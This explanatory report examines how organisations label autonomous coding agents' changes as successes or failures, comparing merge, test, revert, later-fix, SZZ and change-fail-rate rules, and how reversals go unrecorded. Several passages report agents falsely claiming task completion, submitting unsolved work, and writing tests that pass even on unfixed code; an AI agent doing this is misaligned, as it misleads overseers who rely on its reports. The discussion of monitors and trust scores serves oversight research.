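# Detecting the failures of autonomous agents from outcomes, and what outcome measures miss

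## What does an outcome measure say about an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is a software system in which a large language model plans a series of steps towards a user's goal and carries them out with tools, without a person approving each step. This definition is slightly shortened from *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, which also requires that the agent keep its state from one interaction to the next. It excludes chatbots that only answer questions and conventional scripts with no language model. Agents often act before anyone has checked what they are doing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that their failures can therefore do harm with no opportunity for a human to intervene.

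Autonomous agents act on different things. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a coding agent that edits files, a browser agent that submits forms and a service agent that modifies a booking. Each agent alters something outside itself. A "change" is one such alteration, sized so that somebody could accept, reject or undo it as a whole. For coding agents the usual unit is the pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before a maintainer merges it into the project. For a customer-service agent it might be a single refund. The unit is a convention, and it affects the failure rate. If an agent's work contains ten defects, each in a separate pull request, its failure rate is 20% when it delivers that work in fifty pull requests and 5% when it delivers it in two hundred.

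An outcome measure is a record of events that follow a change, such as merges, test results, reverts, later fixes and incidents. People review only some of what agents produce, so organisations rely on these records when deciding how far to trust an agent.

### From a change to an oversight policy

Suppose a company lets an agent alter its billing code. The agent opens a pull request, the tests pass, and a maintainer merges it on 1 March. The company then monitors the change for thirty days, called the observation window. Anything that happens in this window counts as an outcome of the change, such as a revert, a fix that names the change, or an outage of the billing system. When the window closes, a rule based on these outcome measures determines whether the change gets a failure label. The company combines a year of labels into a trust score, which in its simplest form is the share of the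 agent's changes with no failure label. Under an oversight policy, the score then determines which of the agent's next changes a human must review.

Hardly anyone files a report that a change worked. The rule in this procedure counts a change as a success if no report marks it as a failure, so it groups changes that worked with changes whose failures nobody recorded.

*Soei* (2026), a framework for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, sets out five levels of autonomy, from an agent that may only suggest code to one that merges and deploys code by itself within a policy. An agent gains a level for one class of tasks when its scorecard meets the requirements for that level. It loses the level automatically when replayed tests or production evidence push a metric past a threshold. The design is sensible, but a production failure that nobody records can't trigger a demotion.

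A good record reduces checking even without a formal rule. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust as the reduction in costly verification when a model could remember a teammate's reliable record, compared with a memoryless version of the same model. The more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%, while the smaller ones hardly changed theirs. The experiment involved AI models checking other AI models, and human reviewers may well behave differently, but it gives some idea of how much a good record can reduce checking. Trust also returned only gradually after a failure, so an agent whose failure goes unlabelled may avoid a long period of closer checking.

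Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes such arrangements as a dependency chain: "Each layer determines what the next may trust." She adds that it is often easier to add machinery late in the chain than to fix the early measurement, yet people use that same measurement to assess the new machinery. It is easy to make this mistake with failure labels. A trust score computed from ten thousand changes has a smaller margin of error than one computed from a thousand, but if the labeling rule misses the same kinds of failure every time, the extra data does not correct the score.

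### Sensitivity and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how wrong the labels are. Sensitivity, written *s*, is the share of true failures that are labeled as failures. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound changes that are wrongly labeled as failures. A true failure without a failure label is a missed failure. The change did harm or did not do its job, but it is still recorded as a success. The table below works through a hypothetical example of 1,000 changes.

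| | Labelled failure | Labelled success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly failed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

Here *s* = 40/100 = 0.4 and *f* = 9/900 = 0.01. The rule is right on 931 of the 1,000 changes, and 40 of the 49 changes it labels as failures are real failures. But a rule that labelled every change a success would be right on 900. The organisation also sees only the bottom row of the table, 49 failures and 951 successes, and cannot tell from that row that 60 of the successes are actually failures.

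The plain trust score is 95.1%, but only 90% of the agent's changes are sound. If the oversight policy waives review for any agent above 95%, this agent goes unreviewed because some of its failures were missed. Everything after the labelling step works as designed, since the score is summed correctly from the labels and the policy compares it correctly with the threshold.

A detector's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate mean little without each other. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk, starting from runs that were correct by construction and injecting one fault at a time, so it was known in advance which of the 400 runs were faulty. A model with 8 billion parameters, told to check every step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 clean ones, so its high sensitivity did not show that it could tell them apart.

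### Outcomes against process

The alternative to judging an agent by outcomes is to judge its process, reading what it did step by step. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes doing this live, with automated monitoring that tracks the agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a human.

Checking outcomes costs less than reading an agent's steps. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* that a team already knows, at no extra cost, whether the work passed its visible check and what it cost to produce. By contrast, the 20,825 judging calls in their experiment used 42.5 million tokens of input (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can add costs comparable to those of deploying it.

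Outcome measures can also be applied at large scale. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) compared five coding agents over 33,596 GitHub pull requests, using the platform's record of which ones maintainers had merged. The merged share ranged from 82.59% for OpenAI Codex to 43.04% for Copilot. These shares are harder to interpret because maintainers merged a larger share of documentation and build changes than of bug fixes and performance work, so an agent's rate depends partly on the tasks people give it.

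Perhaps the best argument for using outcomes, such as an outage or a colleague reverting the agent's change, is that they need not rely on the agent's own account. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 tasks and confirmed false claims of completion from every model. Jarmak reports a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work in all of its trials but had solved the task in 44% of them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation and the validation that justify its action. In 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, they found clearly visible monitoring traces in 37 and a clearly visible independent validator in 4, though companies may have checks that they do not publish.

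That independence is limited, because a coding agent may write the tests that its own change must pass. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that for most of the merged fixes it checked for this, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Passing such tests cannot show that the fix made anything faster. Process monitoring can also be independent of the agent's account if it uses tool calls and their results rather than the agent's stated reasoning. *GroundEval* (2026) does this because a model's explanation does not always match how it reached its answer.

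In Mohammadi's support desk, the written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. If the agent skips the check but refunds the correct amount, the refund and the reply to the customer are the same as in a proper run. Of the 300 injected faults, 175 were silent, meaning that the case still ended in the right refund or escalation. A check of the end state would catch only the other 125, a sensitivity of 0.42, with no false alarms. A 14-billion-parameter model that read every step caught 86% of the faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

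That is a large gain, but the experimenter chose the mix of faults, so the 0.42 is not an estimate for real agents. A hundred clean runs also cannot rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of the model's flags would be wrong. The step-reading model was also poor at checking what the agent told the customer. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model flagged one of the four every time it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

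Yan and colleagues found a much smaller gain from reading the steps. Their agents wrote regression tests, which are meant to catch a bug if it comes back, for bugs that nobody had yet fixed. The visible outcome was whether the test ran and failed on the buggy code, as it should. A hidden check also required the test to pass once the real fix was in, pass again on a repeat, and keep failing under an unrelated patch. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that ran and failed, and only 208 of those (28.8%) met the hidden check. Labelling runs by the visible outcome alone therefore catches 533 of the 1,047 bad runs and misses 514, a sensitivity of 0.51, again with no false alarms. The agents were small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger agents would probably produce fewer bad runs.

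Although there was plenty for a process judge to find, four judges built on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters gave no gain distinguishable from zero over predictions from the visible outcome and the cost. The gain was measured in AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen good run above a randomly chosen bad one. A judge with 32 billion parameters added 0.050, but eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests, supplied most of that. Telling the large judge the visible outcome raised its standalone AUC by 0.103, which suggests that a process judge that sees the outcome may partly be scoring the outcome rather than the process.

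The results most likely differ because the support desk has a written procedure, so anyone who compares the agent's steps with it can see when one was skipped. No such document exists for a test that fails for the wrong reason. Reading the steps helps most where someone has already written down what they should be. Even then, the monitor must also be tested, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a monitor that is itself an agent inherits the reliability limits of the agents it supervises.

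Process monitoring can catch a failure before it does harm, which no improvement in outcome measures can match. Partnership on AI classes financial transactions and data deletion as irreversible. When one of these actions goes wrong, the failure label arrives too late to prevent the harm and can only inform the next decision.

### Why a failure goes unlabelled

The 60 missed failures in the table could have escaped for quite different reasons, and the reason decides whether anyone can recover them later.

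Sometimes a person corrects an agent's mistake without recording it as a correction. For example, a colleague might notice that the agent's edit broke the invoice totals, restore the old lines and describe the change as "tidy up". A search for the word "revert" would miss this failure, but it could be found in the project's version history by comparing the file before the agent's edit with the file after the colleague's.

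Other harm is never corrected. The refund without an eligibility check may well be an example, since the customer is content and later events need not reveal the missing step. A performance fix that speeds nothing up can also stay in the code uncorrected for years. Searching the later history won't reveal such harm because it contains no correction, so someone has to inspect the change itself or the steps that led to it.

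The window can also close too early. Suppose an agent introduces an error into a year-end tax routine on 1 March, and the error appears in December, eight months after a thirty-day window has closed. The measure won't count it, even if the team documents the correction perfectly. On the day the window closes, failures that will surface later and failures that nobody will ever notice are both indistinguishable from successes.

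Such choices can change a study's overall conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) surveys studies of what happens to agents' code after merge. Xia and Miller tracked added lines in 182 repositories and found that agents' code disappeared at a similar rate to human code but needed more defect fixes. Another study in the survey found that human lines consistently lasted longer than those of every agent it examined. A longer measurement window would catch some of the late failures, but the score would then describe the agent as it was months ago, and the organisation may be running a different model by then.

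## How are an agent's changes labelled as successes or failures?

A labelling rule needs an observation window and a trigger, the event that causes a change to be labelled a failure. Software teams and researchers mostly use six rules, several of which predate coding agents.

| Rule | A change gets a failure label if… | Window | Typical missed failure | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
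| Merge | a maintainer closes the pull request without merging it | Ends with the decision | A faulty change that a maintainer merges | A sound change that duplicates another |
| Tests | an automated test fails | Ends at the merge | A fault that no test covers | A test stricter than the task |
| Documented revert | a later message or branch name announces that it undoes the change | Varies, often open | An undoing that nobody announces | A revert made for a redesign |
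| Later fix | a later bug fix edits the same file | Usually 7 to 30 days | A fix in another file, or a late one | A fix to something else in the file |
| SZZ | a later bug fix alters a line that the change wrote | Open | A fix that only adds lines | A fix that also tidies a harmless line |
| Change fail rate | the release containing it needs immediate repair | Shortly after release | Harm that nobody notices at once | A sound change released with a faulty one |

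Several of the studies below use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. It mostly covers December 2024 to July 2025, so the studies' failure rates describe agents that are now more than a year old, but the weaknesses they show in the labelling rules are less outdated.

### Merged or closed

GitHub records when each pull request was opened, merged and closed, so the merge rule needs only timestamps. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) counts a pull request as merged if it has a merge time, as closed if it has only a closing time, and as open if it has neither. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, maintainers had merged 71.5% and closed 21.6%, while 6.9% were still open. The label is usually available quickly, as the median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

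Open pull requests have no label yet, so an analyst who includes them in the total when calculating the merge rate counts them as failures. Copilot had a notably larger share of pull requests still open than the other agents did, which partly explains its low merge rate.

A closed pull request is weak evidence of failure, because maintainers close them for many reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from 11,048 closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). They dropped 1,249 that only bots had reviewed and read a sample of 717 by hand, with two people judging each one. The sample held 353 rejected pull requests:

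- In 126 (35.7%) the agent had clearly failed. A test or another automated check had failed, for example, or a reviewer had written that the change did not work.
- In 110 (31.2%) the reason lay in the workflow. Somebody had already submitted the same change, a newer one had replaced it, the discussion had gone quiet, or the pull request was only a trial.
- In 117 (33.1%) the readers found no visible reason, often because the maintainer had closed the pull request without a comment.

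Between 35.7% and 68.8% of the failure labels in the sample are right, depending on how many of the unexplained closures were the agent's fault. The range is 24% to 55% for Devin, whose pull requests maintainers often closed for workflow reasons, and 48% to 83% for Codex. A closed pull request therefore tends to be weaker evidence against Devin than against Codex, and comparing their merge rates probably exaggerates how much worse Devin's code is.

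The success labels have problems too, because a merged pull request counts as the agent's success even if a human repaired it first. Among 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found 28 that the agent had revised after a reviewer's feedback and another 28 in which a reviewer had added code before merging. Together these make up 15.4% of the merges, including 29 of Copilot's 49 but only 1 of Codex's 167. No such exchange appeared in 79.1% of the merges. Some of those changes were presumably good enough to need no comment, and others may have been merged without anyone reading them closely.

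### Tests passed

The test rule labels a change a failure if its final version fails any of the project's automated tests. The rule only counts test results from before the merge, so it misses any failure that appears once the change is in use.

The best evidence on what tests miss comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that sets agents real problems from open-source projects and scores their solutions with tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked the projects' maintainers to judge solutions that had passed. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have refused roughly half, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. This suggests that labelling solutions by whether they pass tests gives quite different results from labelling them by whether they are fit to merge. The figure is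 not a direct estimate of how many faults tests miss, because a maintainer can also refuse working code that is hard to maintain. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Tests also label some correct changes as failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because their writers meant to check one particular change and not every valid solution. For example, if a test requires the exact wording of an error message, an agent that solves the problem but words the message differently will fail.

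### Documented reverts

A commit is one saved step in a project's version history. When a developer undoes a commit with Git's revert command, Git writes a default message that starts with "Revert" and includes the original commit's identifier, so analysts can search for these messages. GitHub also has a Revert button, which creates a new pull request that undoes a merged one, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*. GitHub automatically names the new pull request's branch using the word "revert", the original pull request's number and the original branch name, so analysts can match the two pull requests exactly.

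If undoing a pull request would conflict with later edits, GitHub advises that the developer may have to revert individual commits by hand instead of using the button. Those reverts may not have the automatic branch name. Conflicts become more likely as other people build on the change, so the branch-name rule probably misses more reverts of old and heavily used code than of recently merged code.

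Two large datasets allow a comparison with humans. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and compared revert rates for three agents. Gupta (2026), in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, used the automatic branch names on pull requests that passed through Greptile from 15 March to 14 April 2026. Gupta co-founded Greptile, which sells automated code review, and nobody outside the company can check the data.

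| Source | Unit | Agent | Agent's revert rate | Human revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Gupta | Merged pull request | Codex | 0.12% | 0.27% |
| Gupta | Merged pull request | Claude | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| Gupta | Merged pull request | Cursor | 0.34% | 0.27% |
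| Gupta | Merged pull request | Devin | 0.35% | 0.27% |

Claude's rate is about six times higher in one dataset than in the other, and the human rate differs by a similar factor. This probably reflects differences in the units, projects and search method more than any difference in the code. Only comparisons within a dataset mean much, and some of those are unreliable too. Gupta's rates for Cursor and Devin correspond to only about 25 and 39 reverts, so chance could explain why they differ from the human rate. His rates for Codex and Claude are too far below the human rate for chance to explain the difference.

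*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Of 33,580 agent pull requests, 2.66% contained at least one reverting commit, ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. But these are pull requests that contain a revert, not pull requests that somebody later reverted. An agent may try something, undo it and deliver a sound result within one pull request. The measure also favours agents that submit their work as a single commit, because those pull requests have no earlier commit of their own to undo. In another sample from the same period, the median merged pull request had one commit for Codex and four for Copilot.

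Counting reverts as failures also produces false alarms. Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits and assigned 22.13% of the reasons to functional incorrectness, 22.33% to unintended side effects and overengineering, 17.71% to code quality and 12.47% to trouble with dependencies (outside packages that a project relies on). Whether overengineered code that works counts as a failure depends on what the team asked for. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as a main outcome, because developers also revert changes during redesign, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and other maintenance. The rule also misses changes that developers undo without describing it as a revert.

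### A later fix to the same file

Bug fixes are more common than reverts, so they provide more labels. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from the same repositories. Under the merge rule, all the agent pull requests were successes. The study marked a merge as possibly faulty if another pull request with the task type "fix" merged into the same repository within the next 30 days and edited at least one of the same files, not counting boilerplate such as changelogs.

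Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% met these conditions. Busy files attract fixes for many reasons, so the researchers then checked whether each fix corrected the specific change before it. Two people judged 50 pairs of changes and fixes, and a language model judged the rest. A human rechecked 60 pairs that the model had called direct fixes and confirmed 54. After this step, 4.5% of the merges still had a failure label. If those were the only real failures, the rule without this check wrongly labelled 829 of 4,302 sound changes, a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

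Agents did worse than humans under this rule. Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges were followed by a verified fix. Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Comparing within repositories rules out the explanation that agents work on buggier projects, but the gap could still arise because people give agents different tasks. The difference would also be small if the true odds ratio were near the low end of the interval.

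The agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 69.6% of the fixes, while humans opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. Because a fix is itself a merged pull request, it also counts as a success. An agent that breaks something and then repairs it therefore gets one failure and one success, or two successes under the plain merge rule. A more careful agent that gets the change right the first time gets only one success.

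Some variants of the rule ignore an author's follow-ups to their own work. Gupta, for example, counts a file as reworked only if a different author edits it within seven days, reasonably, because people often deliver one piece of work in several steps. By that count, Codex (5.7%) and Claude (8.1%) had lower rework rates than humans (10.0%), and Devin (13.5%) had a higher one. But if an agent makes most of its own repairs under its own account, leaving them out discards most of the evidence of its mistakes. Codex had the lowest rework rate of the agents in Gupta's data but the highest verified-fix rate, 5.5%, in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. The counting rule may be only part of the reason, because the two samples also differ in other ways.

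Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their verified rates as minimums. Their rule misses fixes in other files, fixes after 30 days and fixes inside a pull request of another type.

### SZZ: tracing a fix back to its cause

SZZ takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It works backwards from a bug fix to the commit that probably introduced the bug, in three steps:

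1. Find the commits that fix bugs, usually from keywords in their messages or links to bug reports.
2. For every line that a fix deletes or changes, look up the commit that last touched that line. Git has a command for this, `git blame`.
3. Discard commits that cannot be responsible, such as those made after somebody reported the bug. The remaining commits get a failure label.

If a fix changes line 40 of a billing file, and an agent's commit from 1 March was the last to touch that line, the agent's commit is labelled a failure. The fix can come at any time, which is an advantage over a 30-day rule, but older changes have had more time to be labelled. A fair comparison between agents and humans has to give both groups' changes the same amount of time.

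SZZ makes errors both when it searches for bug fixes and when it traces them back to earlier changes. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Herbold and colleagues, who found that about half of the "bug fixes" SZZ identified were not bug fixes, mostly because people had mislabelled the reports. They also found that SZZ missed about a fifth of the real fixes. Tracing produces false alarms too. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes how the basic version of SZZ treats a change to a comment or a blank line like any other. If a developer fixes a bug and corrects a nearby comment in the same commit, this version gives a failure label to whoever last edited the comment. Later versions filter out comments, formatting and refactoring.

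Lyu and colleagues tested the tracing step on the Linux kernel, whose developers have since 2013 named the faulty commit in the message of the fix. This gave them 76,046 pairs of fixes and causes, identified by people who knew the code. All six implementations they tried had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60. Precision is the share of labelled commits that really were at fault, so about half of the labels were wrong. Recall is the share of faulty commits that the tool found. It corresponds to the sensitivity *s*, but only for bugs that somebody fixed and documented, and sensitivity to all failures is lower.

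Many of the misses come from the method's assumption that a fix removes or alters the faulty line. About 17.5% of the Linux fixes only added lines, so the method had no line to trace. An agent that omits a check for empty input leaves this kind of bug, because the fix is to add the check. In more than 13% of cases, the faulty commit and the fix had no file in common. For example, one commit changed a constant that several files shared but did not update one of them, and the fix was in that file.

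Language models have improved the tracing of bugs to the commits that introduced them. *AgentSZZ* (2026) gives an agent the fix and lets it explore the repository for the cause. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 27.2% over earlier methods that used language models. The best-performing method in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) is simpler. It collects every earlier commit to the affected files, and the model searches them for short strings taken from the fix. Both approaches can be used when the fix removed no lines, but only on bugs that somebody has already fixed.

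Using SZZ, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a slightly lower share of bug-introducing commits than humans' at every stage of development. Khosravani and Mockus used a coarser version of SZZ. For bug fixes made by humans, they measured how often the previous commit to the same file came from an agent, then divided that by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means that the agent's commits precede fixes as often as expected by chance. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

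These seemingly impressive ratios count only fixes by humans. If agents repair most of their own bugs, as they did in the follow-up-fix study, the ratios leave out most of those bugs. Khosravani and Mockus call this the weakest of their quality measures for another reason. Their collection was missing 15–46% of the later commits, so the commit that appeared to come just before a fix often did not.

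### Change fail rate

DORA is a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software. Its unit is the deployment, the act of putting a new version into use. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines the change fail rate as the ratio of deployments that "require immediate intervention following a deployment", likely a rollback to the earlier version or an urgent repair. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, instead defines it as the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production. The difference matters when, for example, a deployment starts producing wrong invoices, because it has caused a failure at once but doesn't appear to need immediate intervention until somebody notices.

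In 2024 DORA added the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in production. It is poorly suited to labelling individual changes because it counts the repairs, not the changes that made them necessary.

The change fail rate is closer to real harm than any rule based only on version history. However, it was designed for teams, and using it to judge an agent requires knowing which change caused each failure. Suppose a company makes 100 deployments of 20 changes each, and five deployments fail because of one faulty change apiece. If every change in a failed deployment is labelled a failure, the label is right for the five faulty changes and wrong for 95 sound ones. To identify the faulty changes, the company has to investigate each incident or deploy changes one at a time. DORA recommends smaller batches anyway, because they are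 easier to recover from.

Harvey also warns against comparing the metrics across very different applications, and against making them a target, which tempts teams to game them. Both warnings apply to agents. For example, an agent that works on an internal website will tend to trigger fewer urgent repairs than one that works on payments, regardless of the quality of its code.

### The same agent under different rules

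An agent's standing against humans can reverse when the rule changes.

| Agent | Worse than humans | Better than humans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Reverts: 1.38% against 1.03% (Khosravani and Mockus) | SZZ ratio: 0.38, where chance is 1 (Khosravani and Mockus) |
| Devin | Reverts per 1,000 merges: 3.50 against 2.72 (Gupta) | Critical flags per 10,000 lines: 0.038 against 0.099 (Gupta) |
| Claude | Flags for real but non-critical bugs per 10,000 lines: 2.34 against 1.94 (Gupta) | Reverts per 1,000 merges: 1.80 against 2.72 (Gupta) |
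| Coding agents together | Verified later fixes: 3.68% against 2.34% (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Slightly lower share of bug-introducing commits (*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*) |

The flags are warnings from Greptile's reviewing software, which reads the code before the merge, so they are not outcome measures. They may still help explain the revert rate. Gupta suggests that Devin may sometimes complete the wrong task. A reviewer looking for bugs would find little to flag in such a change, but the team would still revert it. He says he cannot confirm this from his data.

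Even under a single labelling rule, agents can look worse than people on small changes and better on large ones. Gupta compared pull requests by the same developers with and without signs that an agent had written them. The agent-written ones had a 12% higher revert rate among those that touched one file, but a 28% lower rate among those that touched more than ten. An organisation that gives its agents mostly small jobs could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that gives them large ones. Developers may also keep the riskiest changes for themselves, which would make agents look more reliable than they are at every size of change.

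All these comparisons assume the analyst knows which changes came from an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with traces of Claude Code, but only 28,154 of them (3.3%) turned up in a search for its account name. An analyst who relied on the account name would count the rest as human. If agents do worse than humans, that mistake makes the humans look worse too and hides part of the difference.

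### One change under every rule

The company from the earlier example lets its agent change how the billing code rounds tax. This hypothetical change, pull request 812, has the following history.

- **1 March.** The tests pass and a maintainer merges the pull request.
- **2 March.** The company deploys it with eleven other changes. Nobody notices a problem.
- **9 March.** A colleague merges a bug fix for a date format elsewhere in the same file.
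- **20 April.** A customer reports that credit notes are a cent out. The agent's rounding is wrong for negative amounts. A developer adds a three-line correction to the credit-note file and leaves the agent's lines alone.
- **15 June.** The company moves its tax calculations to an outside service, and a developer removes the old code by pressing Revert on pull request 812.

The change failed, since it produced wrong credit notes for seven weeks.

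| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Success | A maintainer merged it |
| Tests | Success | No test covered credit notes |
| Change fail rate | Success | The deployment needed no immediate repair |
| Later fix, 30 days, unchecked | Failure | The date fix edited the same file |
| Later fix, 30 days, checked | Success | The date fix did not correct the agent's change, and the real fix came too late |
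| SZZ | Success | The real fix removed no lines |
| Documented revert, 30 days | Success | The revert came after 106 days |
| Documented revert, no time limit | Failure | The branch name starts with "revert-812" |

The two failure labels are correct by accident. One comes from an unrelated date format and the other from a business decision, so the change would have received both even if the agent had rounded every amount correctly. Checking the later fix by hand removes most false alarms from that rule, but here it turns a correct label into a wrong one. If the developer had corrected the rounding on the agent's line in April, SZZ would also have labelled the change a failure, and that label would have been based on the rounding error.

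## How does a reversal go unrecorded?

The revert rule labeled pull request 812 a failure because the developer removed its code with GitHub's Revert button. If the developer had deleted the same lines by hand and called the commit "move tax to outside service", the rule would have missed the removal, and the pull request would still have counted as a success. That would have been an undocumented reversal, a later change that restores all or most of the earlier state without being recorded as a reversal. A developer may do this with no intent to hide anything, since deleting lines is often quicker than looking up which pull request they came from.

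### Four ways to undo a change without a record

The simplest way is for someone to delete the code by hand in a commit about something else. A developer upgrading a payment library might find that the agent's retry code gets in the way, delete it, and commit everything as "upgrade payment library". Another agent, asked to make failing tests pass, may remove the first agent's lines and describe its work as a test fix. The version history still contains the deletion, but a search for reverts would miss it because the commit title doesn't mention one.

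Developers can also change the history itself. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) describes two common ways to do this in Git. Amending changes an existing commit, including its message and content. Rebasing replaces a series of commits with a new series, and the developer can drop some commits or squash several into one. Suppose a developer reverts the agent's change with Git's revert command, makes four more commits, and squashes all five into one called "prepare spring release". The squashed commit still undoes the agent's change, but it may no longer include the automatic revert message. If the developer instead drops the agent's commit from the main branch, the branch's history no longer shows the change, while GitHub still lists the pull request as merged.

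Rewriting history also breaks the link between a revert message and the commit it names. A commit's identifier depends on the commits before it, so altering one commit changes the identifiers of all the commits that build on it. A revert message that names the old identifier then points to a commit outside the current history. Git eventually deletes such leftover commits to save space, according to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022). Rebasing also resets the time each commit was recorded but keeps the time the author wrote it, so an analyst who starts the observation window at the recorded time would start it too late.

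*Altered Histories* detects rewriting by comparing two copies of a repository from different dates and looking for commits in the earlier copy that are missing from the later one. This works only if somebody kept the earlier copy. A missing commit is also weak evidence of a reversal, because correcting a typo in one old commit message can give hundreds of later commits new identifiers without changing any code.

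A third way is to switch the feature off. Many teams put new features behind a setting that turns them on or off without a code change. If the agent's new invoice layout confuses customers, an operator can turn it off in a minute. Customers then no longer see the layout, but all the agent's code is still in the repository.

Finally, the operations team can roll back a deployment by putting an earlier version back into service. The repository still contains the agent's change, and the next deployment may bring it back. A team that logs its rollbacks will count this one in its change fail rate, but an analyst who has only the repository won't know it happened.

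### Searching messages and branch names

The first detector is the documented-revert rule, which searches later commit messages and branch names for the word "revert" together with an identifier of the agent's change. It works best in projects that require developers to explain reversals. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) applied it to the Linux kernel by searching for messages with "revert" followed by a commit identifier. To undo a patch that has reached the main Linux code, a developer must submit another patch that explains why and goes through the usual approval process. The same search will probably miss more reversals at a company that lets developers delete code without comment.

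The search also has to cover a long enough period. In the Linux study, the median time from integration to revert was 20 days for one kind of patch, 60 for another and 250 for the third. A 30-day window would have missed more than half of the reverts of the last two kinds, even though developers had documented all of them.

### Matching content hashes

The second detector ignores messages and compares the files themselves. It uses a hash, a short string computed from a file's content. Identical files have the same hash, and two different files practically never do. Identity matching has three steps:

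1. Compute the hash of the file as it was just before the agent's change.
2. Compute the hash of each version after the change.
3. If a later version has the same hash as the version before the change, somebody has restored the file exactly, so mark the change as reversed.

The method takes little computation, since Git already stores content under its hash. Wikipedia uses it as well. *Detect manual reverts*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, describes how to recognise when an editor restores an old version without using the built-in undo or rollback functions. The software compares the hash of the new version with those of the page's recent versions, 15 by default, because searching a page's whole history would take too long. It doesn't detect the restoration of a version older than those.

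Identity matching fails when somebody edits the file between a change and its reversal. In an example on Wikimedia Phabricator, one person edits a page, another makes an unrelated edit, and a third undoes the first edit. The first edit is gone, but the page matches no earlier version because the second edit is still there.

Reverting a change to code often doesn't restore the exact earlier state. In the notation of *Decentralized Collaborative Knowledge Management using Git* (2018), a change takes the state from G⁰ to G, and reverting it means applying the inverse difference, Δ(G, G⁰), to the current state. If the current state is still G, the result is G⁰ and the hashes match. If other people have committed work since the change, Git has to merge the inverse difference with that work, and the result is usually a state that never existed before. *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git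 Diff and Merge* (2025) describes Git's revert as a merge of this kind. So even a revert made with Git's own command leaves no matching hash if someone else's edit to the same file is still in place.

Exact restorations are the most common type of revert on Wikipedia, according to *Research:Revert*, a Wikimedia page about ways to detect reverts. They probably make up a smaller share of reversals in code, because a developer often has to keep other people's later work in the same file, while Wikipedia's editors can restore a whole page with a click.

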